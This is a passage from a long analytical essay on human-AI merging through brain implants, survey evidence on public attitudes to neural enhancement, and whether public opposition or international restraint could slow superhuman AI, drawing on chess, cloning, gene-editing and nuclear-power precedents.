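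UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity, and advises against non-therapeutic use in children. It is not binding. It addresses pressure from employers, but it could not stop Ana's clients from choosing Ben.

Preventing that kind of exclusion would require either limiting what Ben could do with his implant or giving Ana an income that did not depend on competing with him. Moravec's pension would be such an income, since she would receive it whether or not she kept her clients. But she could rely on it only as long as human voters could still tax the machines.

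## The view that machines will outrun any merger

An implant would win Ben clients only if they still wanted a human lawyer. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, doubts that merging will become possible while human thinking still adds anything to a machine's. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he asks whether AIs and humans will merge and answers "not by default". If he is right, most people will neither embrace nor resist merging, because no worthwhile merger will be available in time.

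His prediction is about the personal choice. Someone who agrees with it could still want superhuman AI built, or want it banned.

### Tools people put down

Alexander points out that people have never merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops, although surgeons could implant a sword or a gun in somebody's arm. He calls that "just a terrible idea". One problem is that people need to put tools down when they finish using them, as a carpenter does with a saw.

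People do accept devices inside the body when they work better there. A pacemaker has to touch the heart, and surgeons put artificial lenses into the eyes of people who could have worn glasses. Those devices correct a problem, so they aren't quite the tools Alexander has in mind, but they weaken his argument from history, which doesn't settle whether AI would be more useful inside the skull than outside it.

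Sweden provides a small test of whether healthy people will adopt an implanted tool. Since about 2015, several thousand Swedes have had a chip the size of a grain of rice injected into a hand, mostly to open doors or carry train tickets. The injection takes seconds and is far less risky than brain surgery. Even so, nearly everyone else has kept using cards and phones, which do the same jobs.

### A calculator in the head

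Alexander imagines an implant that works out 7 + 5 when its owner thinks of the sum, and says it wouldn't be much better than a handheld calculator. Much the same is true of harder questions. Suppose Ana spends 15 seconds typing a question to an AI system, 75 seconds reading the answer and a minute thinking about it. An implant that sent her question instantly would cut the total from 150 seconds to 135, or by 10%. If she could ask aloud in 4 seconds, the implant would save her only about 3%.

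To save much more time, a device would have to shorten the reading or the thinking. Alexander thinks this would mean rewiring every section of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain still belonged to its owner.

Bostrom defends enhancement in general, but in *Superintelligence* (2014) he was just as doubtful about implants. He pointed out that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and that a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. He argued that sending in more data would not make a person think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that use it, which is nearly all of them. A device that could do all that would amount to human-level AI, and it could run on a computer outside the skull, so its owner would not need surgery.

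Bostrom moves rather quickly from improving a brain to replacing it. An air traffic controller who wants to track forty aircraft needs help with one kind of memory, and a device might provide it without taking over the rest of her mind. But an AI system able to track forty aircraft could also show them on her screen and warn her when two were on course to collide. The implant would be worth having only if holding the aircraft in memory let her do something she couldn't do by looking at the screen.

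He also doubted that anyone could download knowledge from one brain into another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way, according to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter. Brains may differ less when they control movement. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which Neuralink adapted software trained on one participant's brain signals for use with another's. The adapted software kept 99% of its settings and worked better than the second participant's existing version. But a command to move a cursor left is much simpler to share than an understanding of contract law.

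Bostrom also objected to the risks of surgery, including infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency and memory. Those implants stimulate structures deep in a diseased brain, so the result may not apply to a device that only records near the surface. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink, which had 21 participants at the time, said it had seen no serious adverse events caused by its device. If one patient in ten had a serious complication, there would still be about an 11% chance of seeing none in a group of 21.

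### How long people helped chess programs

Alexander also argues that a combined mind would soon do worse than AI alone, citing chess as evidence. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Alexander writes that for about ten years afterwards, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but that the human now adds nothing.

The period was probably longer than that. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament on the Playchess website that was open to any combination of people and computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. In a similar tournament in 2014, teams won 53 games and programs on their own won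 42, according to Kevin Kelly's Wired article *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World*. So the teams kept at least a narrow lead for 17 years after Deep Blue's victory.

Programs have improved so much since then that Alexander's conclusion is hard to dispute. The main international correspondence chess federation lets players consult programs, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. If the players were still adding much, the better players should win more often.

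In 2014 one reader of *SRG 4* argued that a human and an AI together would always be more intelligent than the AI alone, because the AI would have serious gaps that the human could fill. This is true as long as the gaps exist and the human knows where they are. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor overrules it in 20. If she corrects 5 of its mistakes and spoils 15 of its right answers, the two together get only 80 right. She improves on the machine only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules it, and that becomes harder as its mistakes become rarer.

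Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text and images, than at making decisions.

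For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, which was no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or failed to pick out the chatbot's correct suggestions. The main problem was that they didn't know which details mattered, rather than that typing was slow. A supporter of merging might say that a shared mind would not lose information in this way, but a better chatbot could ask for the missing details.

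People still add something in less well-defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how long researchers will keep this advantage. Even while people and AI work best together, people may have little need for implants, because the chess teams managed with keyboards and screens.

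Chess also suggests a limit to Alexander's view. Millions of people play and watch human chess with programs banned, although a program on a phone can beat any champion. A player with a useful implant would still have an advantage over human rivals. Alexander says that people who merged would be only "slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else". If the law reserved some legal work for humans, that small advantage might be enough for Ben to take Ana's clients.

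### Implants in late 2026

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind whose results a company uses to apply for permission to sell a device. The trial is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink Receives FDA Approval For 'Pivotal' Brain Implant Trial In ALS Patients*). *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that participants must have little or no use of their hands, and that more than 30 people had received an implant in the company's earlier studies.

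According to Clubic, Musk forecast in July 2024 that Neuralink would have about 1,000 patients by 2026. It had 12 in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. If the number doubled every year from 30, it would pass 1,000 around the beginning of 2032 and a million around the end of 2041. Approval could speed up that growth.

All of Neuralink's trials aim to restore lost functions. Participants use the implant to control a computer or a robotic arm, or to regain speech. The company also plans a device called Blindsight to give blind people some vision, but Clubic reports that nobody has received one.

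China went further in March 2026, when its medical regulator approved NEO, an implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle. The device is a therapy, although its official name includes the words "hand motor augmentation". Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant* says it is for adults aged up to 60 with spinal cord injuries who cannot grasp things with their fingers. The implant uses their brain signals to control an air-powered glove that closes the hand. Surgeons had carried out 36 procedures when the regulator approved it.

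NEO sits outside the brain's outer membrane, which avoids damaging brain tissue but limits what it can detect. Liberal.gr's *Κίνα*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says NEO has fewer channels than some rival implants and is approved only for people who can still move their upper arms to some extent. Another Shanghai company, NeuroXess, has an implant that goes under the membrane and also aims to restore hand movement. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that this implant entered a fast-track review in July 2026, which is not an approval.

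### What ten bits a second can do

Neuralink measures cursor control by asking people to click on squares in a grid. Ten yes-or-no questions can single out one square from 1,024, so a correct click on a grid that size conveys about 10 bits. Someone who makes one correct click a second communicates about 10 bits a second. The score rises with both speed and accuracy.

Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits a second in his first session and later 8.0, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the usual range for an able-bodied mouse user as 8 to 10. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32. That is about 13% faster than its engineers were with a mouse, so someone who can already use one would gain little.

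Typing shows a similar pattern. Tesla North reports that some of Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that the company hopes to produce speech at 140 words a minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a participant in another trial typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. Many office workers already type at 40 words a minute or more, and nearly everyone can already speak at about 140. Musk predicted in October 2026 that the implant would overtake the fastest human speech and typing within a few years, but Tesla Mag notes that Neuralink has published no date or figure for this.

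The American company Paradromics has reported a much higher rate, though not from a person. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, tested its implant on a preclinical benchmark. They estimate that electrodes on the brain's surface transmit about 10 bits a second and devices inside blood vessels about 1. Their result suggests that electronics need not limit the rate to 10, but a fast connection is useful only if the user has that much to send.

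Zheng and Meister's estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second implies that she doesn't. Paradromics disputes the estimate. It gets about 465 bits a second by recording the details of a person's movements ten times a second, and it points out that a pianist reads music, listens and moves her fingers all at once. Both figures can be right, because a movement contains far more detail than the decision to make it. A pianist might want a device that captured every small motion of her hands, but Ana wants to communicate decisions and arguments, so the lower figure is the better guide to what an implant could do for her.

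### Two timetables

Participants in Neuralink's new trial can expect to spend about two years in it, according to unwire.hk, and the regulator may then take another 12 to 18 months to review the results. Even if every participant had joined on the day of the announcement, approval would come between late 2029 and mid-2030. It would cover only people paralysed by ALS, so an implant for healthy people would come later.

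AI has been moving much faster. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Even if the figure doubled only once a year, it would reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, by March 2029.

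AI systems have also improved quickly at mathematics. When Epoch AI released the hardest level of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

Implants have improved more slowly. In 2017 the best participant in an American trial reached 3.7 bits a second, and the other two reached 2.2 and 1.4, according to Scientific American. Going from 3.7 to 11.32 in less than ten years means doubling about every six years. The comparison is a little unfair, since cursor control can't improve forever when a person has to choose what to click. But Bostrom makes the same point about implants, because an AI system that works by itself doesn't have to wait for a person.

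Both AI measures use tasks with answers that people can check, and success at those doesn't show that AI can do everything a lawyer does. Forecasters also disagree about how long the rest will take. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outdo even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. That would give implants more than twenty years to improve. However, a merger would be pointless for Ana once AI could do legal work better without her, even if it hadn't mastered every other occupation.

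### Whether AI could speed up the implants

Kurzweil could answer that the two timetables are connected, because better AI will produce better implants. Some evidence already supports this. A few weeks after Arbaugh's operation, some of the implant's threads pulled out of his brain and his cursor control got much worse. Neuralink changed the software, and his control became better than before. The company later trained AI models on 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants, and says this helped set the record of 11.32 and kept the software working for weeks without recalibration.

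AI may also make some surgery unnecessary. Meta trained a system called Brain2Qwerty on about 22,000 sentences that nine volunteers typed while a scanner measured the magnetic fields around their heads. The system uses those signals and a language model to work out what they are typing. But such scanners are bulky and usually need a shielded room, and the volunteers were already able to type.

In all of these cases, AI got more out of signals that scientists already knew how to record. Kurzweil's reply would have stronger support if an implant let a healthy volunteer solve hard problems better than she could with the same AI on a screen, or if a device put usable knowledge into the brain. Much shorter trials would also support it, and China's government has promised to simplify its reviews, according to Liberal.gr. But patients would still have to live with a new implant for years to show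 that it lasts.

Alexander allows that in the very far future, once AIs have solved these technical problems, a few rich eccentrics might merge. People might also want a merger for reasons other than keeping up with AI, such as new kinds of music or closer friendships. But if people need superhuman AI to invent the merger, they can't rely on the merger to keep up with superhuman AI.

Merging could come first if AI slowed down. A ten-year pause would give implant makers time to develop several generations of devices and test them in trials. People who hope to keep up with machines by merging with them therefore have a reason to support limits on AI. Whether governments could impose such limits depends partly on the public.

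## Whether people want brain enhancement

Most Americans say they would refuse a brain implant that made them think faster, but most would allow one that helped a paralysed patient move again. There is less evidence for other countries. No evidence from any country shows what people would do if a surgeon could actually offer them such an implant.

### What Americans said in 2021

The most detailed survey is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), which questioned 10,260 US adults in the first week of November 2021. Pew had recruited them by drawing home addresses at random, and it weighted their answers to match the adult population. The questions described chips that might one day allow people "to far more quickly and accurately process information", according to Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* (2024).

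When asked whether they would want such a chip, 20% said yes and 78% said no. Pew also asked about widespread use, which 13% called a good idea for society and 56% a bad one, while 31% were unsure. So at least 22% of Americans would refuse an implant themselves without calling widespread use a bad idea. Asked to choose between two statements, 63% agreed that widespread use "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross", while 35% thought it no different from other ways people try to better themselves.

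Many people would refuse an implant even though they expect it to be useful. In the same survey, 62% thought widespread use would definitely or probably make people more productive at work. Since 78% would not want the chip, at least 40% of Americans (62% + 78% − 100%) must expect higher productivity and still not want it. Only 24% thought widespread use would lead people to make better decisions.

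Some of their worries are practical. About half thought that hackers would often access people's information (52%) and that implants would often cause unwanted changes to the brain (51%). 83% wanted regulators to test these implants to a higher standard than ordinary medical devices. Ten years of safe use might settle these worries, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks implants cross a moral line.

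Pew Research Center also found that 59% of respondents would find implants more acceptable if they could be turned off, and 53% if they didn't require surgery. Some of these respondents might still refuse an implant, since a person who moves from strong to mild opposition also finds the idea more acceptable. But the figures do suggest that engineers could weaken the opposition. *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids patients* (Zhou, 2025) reports that one Chinese researcher hopes getting an implant will become as simple as an ear piercing, and that his team expects consumer uses within a decade.

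### Three surveys, three questions

In Pew Research Center's *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants* (2016), 32% of Americans wanted an implant and 66% did not. Pew changed the question before its survey five years later, so the 12-point drop between the two does not show that enthusiasm fell by that much. The 2016 version offered "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information", and many people who feel no need to process information faster would like to concentrate better. Pew also told respondents in 2016 that doctors were already developing these devices for people with an illness or disability.

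In another part of the 2016 survey, support for an implant depended on how its effects were described. Among respondents, 47% called it an appropriate use of technology if it would only bring people up to their own peak abilities, 39% if it would make them much better than their own peak, and 30% if it would take them far above any human to date. That 17-point drop is larger than the difference between the two surveys, so the new wording could account for the whole difference.

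In February 2024, the polling company YouGov asked a third question, whether people would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if the technology became commercially available. Overall, 20% said they would, in online surveys of between 500 and 2,002 adults in each of 17 markets. The match with Pew's 20% is a coincidence, because only 11% of YouGov's American respondents said yes.

| Survey of Americans | What it offered | Yes | No |
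|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2016 | Much better concentration and processing | 32% | 66% |
| Pew Research Center, 2021 | Much faster, more accurate processing | 20% | 78% |
| YouGov, 2024 | A commercial brain chip | 11% | 76% |

YouGov probably found fewer willing people than Pew did because its question, at least as YouGov reports it, doesn't mention any benefit. It might otherwise have found more, since YouGov asked whether people would "consider" enhancement, which takes less commitment than the "want" in Pew's question. In YouGov's survey, 13% of Americans said neither yes nor no, compared with 2% in each Pew survey. Despite these differences, people who said no outnumbered those who said yes by at least two to one in every survey.

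### Outside the West

Americans and Britons were the least willing of all the people YouGov surveyed. In India, 38% would consider an implant, as would 35% in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The Indian sample covered only cities and the Indonesian one represented only people online, so the national figures may be lower, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Willingness also varied within Asia, with 65% of people in both Hong Kong and Singapore saying they would not consider an implant.

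China is especially important because its regulator has already approved an implant for sale. *Factors influencing the social acceptance of brain-computer interface technology* (Xia and Yang, 2024) used face-to-face interviews with 1,923 adults in Anhui province in 2023, who rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to adopt a brain-computer interface if it were legal and feasible. Younger people and those of higher social standing were more willing. The score fell by 0.37 points with each extra year of age, so a 60-year-old would score about 15 points below an otherwise similar 20-year-old.

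But age, health, social standing and the other factors in the model explained less than 5% of the variation in people's answers. The answers may have depended more on what respondents imagined, since the question did not distinguish treatment from enhancement. One person could have been thinking of a stroke patient and another of an office worker.

A more recent Chinese study covered only treatment. In *Beyond privacy calculus*, Wang and Yin (2026) surveyed 337 adults online between April and August 2025 about devices worn on the head to help with conditions such as stroke and depression. The average willingness to use one was 3.93 out of 5. The researchers recruited respondents by having people share the survey through social media and health groups, so 78% had a university degree and 40% had a relevant illness. The results show that therapy without surgery appeals to educated Chinese people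 with an interest in it, but they do not show whether healthy people in China want implants.

Haining, Toh and colleagues gave 1,438 people in Singapore a version of an American questionnaire about genetic technologies, focused on improving a child's education (*Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement*, 2025). Singaporeans found these technologies more morally acceptable than Americans did and were more willing to use them. Choosing an embryo is very different from having brain surgery, but the result is another reason not to assume that the rest of the world shares American attitudes to raising mental ability.

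### Religion and sex

Religion divides Americans on implants more than almost anything else the surveys measured. Pew Research Center measured religiousness by how important religion was to people and how often they prayed and attended services. Among the most religious, 81% said implants meddled with nature, compared with half of the least religious. In 2016, 58% of atheists wanted an implant, while 19% of white evangelical Protestants did.

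Some of the opposition is religious. The 2016 survey asked people who called implants morally unacceptable to explain why, and about a fifth said implants would change God's plan. A few of them mentioned the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation.

Americans might still not want brain implants if they became less religious. In 2021, 44% of the least religious people called widespread use a bad idea, and 20% called it a good one. If everyone had answered as they did, the share in favour would have risen only from 13% to 20%.

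Men are more favourable than women in most of these surveys. In 2021, 20% of American men and 6% of American women called widespread use a good idea. Across YouGov's 17 markets, 25% of men and 15% of women would consider an implant. But Xia and Yang found no difference between the sexes in Anhui. Chinese men and women may agree more, or the gap may shrink when a question also covers medical uses.

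### What the implant is for

The purpose of an implant changes people's answers far more than their religion or sex does. The 2021 survey asked Americans whether they would favour brain implants for four uses:

| Use | Favour |
|---|---|
| Helping paralysed people to move | 77% |
| Treating mental decline in old age | 64% |
| Turning thoughts into text | 32% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% |

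In Pew Research Center's survey, only 8% opposed implants for paralysis, while 42% opposed using them to search the internet and 34% opposed using them to turn thoughts into text. The last two uses are close to the convenience that Kurzweil promised, and they were the least popular of the four Pew asked about. Turning thoughts into text might have been more popular if Pew had mentioned patients who can't speak.

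The 64% for mental decline is the survey result most favorable to Kurzweil. Most people's memory and mental speed decline with age, so an implant that treated the decline could eventually have a very large market even if nobody approved of enhancement. Doctors would also have to decide how much to restore. A woman of 75 might ask for the memory she had at 60 or at 25, and the same device might be able to give her a better memory than she ever had. In 2016, approval fell gradually over a similar range, from 47% for people's own peak abilities to 30% for abilities beyond any human's, which suggests that many people don't see a sharp line between therapy and enhancement.

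An experiment in Germany tested the effect of purpose more directly. Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, randomly assigned 1,142 people to read one of twelve descriptions of a future brain-computer interface. The device could affect sight, concentration or control of the hands, and it could restore a lost ability, maintain an average one, improve it, or extend it beyond the usual human range.

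People were more willing to use a device that restored an ability and less willing to use one that affected concentration, but each difference was only about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. They also judged these uses differently on fairness and morality, and those judgements statistically accounted for both differences. The experiment varied the descriptions but not the moral judgements, so some people may have called a device unfair because they already disliked it.

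All twelve devices were wearable, and the average willingness to use them was 4.63 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. But 77% of Germans told YouGov they would not consider a brain implant. The questions differ in several ways, but the contrast fits Pew's finding that surgery puts people off. Wehrle and colleagues include Volkswagen employees, and the company might have a commercial interest in devices that drivers could wear.

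### What patients would accept

Healthy people who support implants for paralysis would not have to undergo the operation. Lin, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*, asked 71 people who had had a stroke or spinal cord injury whether they would have surgery to place electrodes on the brain. Most said they were moderately or very likely to do it, but the share varied with what they would regain:

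- 70% to grasp and release objects, and 82% to control the fingers and arm finely as well;
- 79% to stand, and 92% to walk at different speeds and turn;
- 73% to feel their legs;
- 98% to control the bladder and bowels.

Developers have concentrated on cursors and hands, while patients were keenest on a function that rarely appears in demonstrations. But the researchers found no statistically significant increase in willingness when they offered more recovery of the same kind. With so few patients, a difference of 12 points could be due to chance. Finer control may also matter little to someone who is already willing to have brain surgery for basic hand movement.

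Even these patients had doubts. Surgical risks worried 77% of them, and 62% worried about how long the device would last.

### From an answer to an operation

Lin and colleagues expect far fewer patients to have the operation than said they would. The history of genetic testing for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, supports them. In surveys from the 1980s, before testing became available, more than half of people at risk typically said they would take a test. Peter Harper and colleagues reported in *Ten years of presymptomatic testing for Huntington's disease* (2000) that fewer than one in five had done so after ten years of testing in Britain.

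People also sometimes do what they said they would not. In *Intention–Behavior Relations* (2002), Paschal Sheeran compared intentions with later behaviour in studies of activities such as exercise and cancer screening. Typically, 53% of people who intended to do something did it, as did 7% of those who did not intend to. If Americans followed the same pattern with implants, about 11% would get one after saying they wanted it (0.53 × 20%) and about 5% would get one after saying they did not (0.07 × 78%). The total of 16% is close to the 20% who told Pew they wanted an implant, but about a third of the people who got one would have told Pew they did not want it.

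That is only an illustration, since deciding to exercise is not much like deciding to have brain surgery, but it does show why refusals matter so much to any forecast. People who say no outnumber those who say yes by nearly four to one, so a modest change of mind among them would outweigh almost anything the other group did.

Such a change can happen quickly. In September 2020, 49% of Americans told Pew they would definitely or probably not get a COVID-19 vaccine if one were available that day (*U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine*). By August 2021, 73% of adults in another Pew survey had received at least one dose. Even if everyone who said yes in 2020 got vaccinated, nearly half of those who said no must have changed their minds.

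Kurzweil could say that people accepted the vaccine after seeing friends take it safely. Those who expect competition to drive adoption could point out that some employers had begun to require it. Both explanations are plausible, and these two surveys can't separate them. But the vaccine was an injection against a disease that was killing thousands of people a week, and a healthy person without a brain implant is in no comparable danger.

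Researchers can now start to compare what people say about implants with what they do. APP's *China’s Brain-Computer Interface tech steps out of laboratory* (2026) reports that a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant of an approved invasive device on 13 July 2026. If many eligible patients turn it down, the enthusiasm in surveys like Lin's will look exaggerated. Wide acceptance, however, would be evidence only of demand for therapy, not enhancement.

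### Worried users

AI products are already a large test of whether worry stops people from using a technology. In Pew's 2021 survey, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. When Pew asked much the same question in 2025, 50% were (*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). OpenAI released ChatGPT between those surveys, and by early 2025 about a third of American adults had used it. In September 2026, OpenAI had about 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide.

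So worry and use grew together, at least in the United States. The worried people and the users could have been different people, since 50% and a third add up to less than 100%. Even so, widespread concern did not prevent rapid adoption. This is better evidence for Kurzweil than his comparison with phones, because pollsters recorded the concern before most people had tried the product.

Chatbot use is weak evidence about whether people want implants, because a chatbot needs no surgery and its user can switch it off. Those two conditions made implants more acceptable to most Americans. Using a chatbot also does not mean consenting to superhuman AI.

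### What the answers mean for each view

These surveys are consistent with Kurzweil's account, but they rule out the idea that most Americans already want an implant. He also can't count on a new generation to change this, because Pew Research Center found the youngest and oldest American adults about equally likely to want one after accounting for religion, education and sex. Familiarity may increase support slightly. Among people who had heard of the idea, 19% called widespread use good for society, compared with 13% of all adults. But 55% of those who had heard of it called it bad, and people who like the idea may be more likely to read about it.

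Sixty percent of Americans think most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became widespread, which is the most relevant figure for those who expect competition to force adoption. At least 38% must therefore expect this pressure but not want an implant themselves, like Ana. Pew did not ask whether they would give in. To estimate how far adoption might spread under the threshold model, researchers would have to ask people whether they would get an implant if a tenth of their colleagues had one, then a quarter, then half.

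Most people agree with the philosophers who want them to refuse enhancement, though not always for the same reasons. Among those who called implants morally unacceptable in 2016, 19% said implants would disrupt nature, and 17% feared that hackers or the powerful would misuse them. Others mentioned God's plan. Better security might ease the fear of misuse and so reduce some of the opposition.

The surveys leave Alexander's view untouched, since machines could outrun any merger even if everyone wanted an implant.

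De Garis's forecast of war fits the evidence least well, at least for implants. He expects people who reject the technology to try to stop others from having it. Yet when Pew Research Center asked which would worry people more if implants became widespread, 47% said that government would go too far in regulating them, and 50% said that it would not go far enough. At least a quarter of Americans must therefore be unwilling to have an implant but more worried about too much regulation than too little. Most Republicans (62%) worried more about too much regulation and most Democrats (64%) about too little, although white evangelicals, who mostly vote Republican, are among the strongest opponents of implants. Someone who dislikes implants but distrusts the government more is unlikely to join de Garis's Terrans, and may not even vote for a ban.

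## Whether public opposition can stop or slow superhuman AI

Stopping superhuman AI would take many people, along with governments or developers willing to act on what they wanted, whereas one person can refuse a brain implant. Two of the defeaters that Chalmers thought could prevent an intelligence explosion depend on people's motives: disinclination, where those who could create more intelligent machines don't want to, and active prevention, where somebody stops them by legal, financial or military means. Either could block an explosion that was technically possible, and Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle.

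### Why a ban might not last

Chalmers nevertheless doubted that active prevention could work indefinitely. When he discussed the idea at West Point, the US Army's academy, the cadets and staff generally agreed that the American government wouldn't try it, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build the machines first. He also suggested that if the first machine more intelligent than any human strongly valued creating even more intelligent ones, people's reluctance might no longer matter, so opponents would have to succeed before it was built.

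In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military or artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This argument works well for accounting software, because whoever has it first gains from it, but it is less convincing for a machine that might kill its makers. A government terrified of superhuman AI would want to build it first only if it feared a rival's machine even more than its own.

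### When it makes sense to race

The AI researcher Grace (2022) examines this choice with simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Two countries can each build powerful AI or wait. A country loses 1 point if it builds, and a country that builds alone takes 10 points from the other. If the AI destroys everything, both countries lose 10 points, in addition to the point each builder has already lost. The table gives one country's average score at three levels of risk.

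| Choice | No risk | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build while the rival waits | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Wait while the rival waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Wait while the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If superhuman AI carries no risk of destruction, each country does better by building it, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build it and end up worse off than if both had waited, like Ana and Ben with their implants. If destruction is certain, neither country should build it. At a 50% risk, each does best by copying the other, so two governments that trusted each other to wait would have nothing to gain by cheating.

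With these scores, a country should build whatever its rival does if the risk is below 45%. But destroying everything scores no worse than losing the race, and Grace says she made the numbers up. If destruction lost a country 100 points instead of 10, it would prefer to wait at any risk above about 8%, provided its rival also waited. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

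Even with the higher cost, a country that expected its rival to build would do better to build too, unless the risk was above 90%. Vinge is therefore right unless governments can trust each other, in which case Grace is right. Which of them is right depends largely on whether each side can check what the other is doing, which is easier while developers need huge data centres to train their best systems.

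Grace also criticizes people for treating a temporary delay as worthless. Chalmers doubts that superhuman AI can be prevented indefinitely, but many opponents would be pleased to delay it by twenty years. Whether a delay would make the machines safer when they arrived is a separate question.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace thinks economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than most people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She also lists valuable technologies that people have deliberately slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, genetic modification of humans and nuclear energy.

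Human cloning is the best counterexample to Altman's claim that any scientific advance physics allows eventually happens. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a baby. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005. In nearly thirty years, nobody has shown that they cloned a person, even in the United States, which has no federal law against it. The science has still advanced, and in 2018 scientists in China announced that they had cloned monkeys.

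But few people want a cloned child. Early attempts would probably cause many miscarriages and illnesses, and a country with a few clones would have no advantage over its neighbours. AI companies, by contrast, already earn billions of dollars from their products, and armies want those products too.

Editing embryos' genes could give a country more of an advantage, since people might use it to improve their children's health or abilities. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Many other countries already had bans. Nobody has publicly reported another such birth, except that of a third child from He's project.

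Grace points out that countries showed this restraint without any explicit agreement. China's response is especially useful evidence, because people who say restraint is hopeless often assume China would never restrain itself. However, the restraint is only eight years old, and several American start-ups were already researching embryo editing in 2025. A country would also have to wait a generation for edited children to grow up, but an AI system is useful as soon as it runs. The ban also survived one violation, the birth of edited twins, whereas a single superhuman AI might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

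Nuclear power resembles AI more closely in the money and national ambition behind it. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear plant, which has never opened. American utilities went about thirty years without ordering a new reactor after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Orders had already been falling because of rising costs and slower growth in demand, so opposition was only one of the causes. Germany decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and closed its last three reactors in 2023.

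These countries gave up nuclear power, a valuable technology, for decades, Austria because of a vote. But France kept getting most of its electricity from reactors, and China built dozens. Austria and Germany could refuse because they had other sources of electricity, and French reactors did not give France power over them. If Germany alone refused to build superhuman AI, it would still face whatever another country built.

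None of these technologies offered a quick military advantage to whoever ignored the restraint. Biological weapons, which a 1972 treaty banned, might have. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The Soviet case supports Vinge's argument where nobody checks compliance, although most countries do seem to have kept the ban.

### What Americans want

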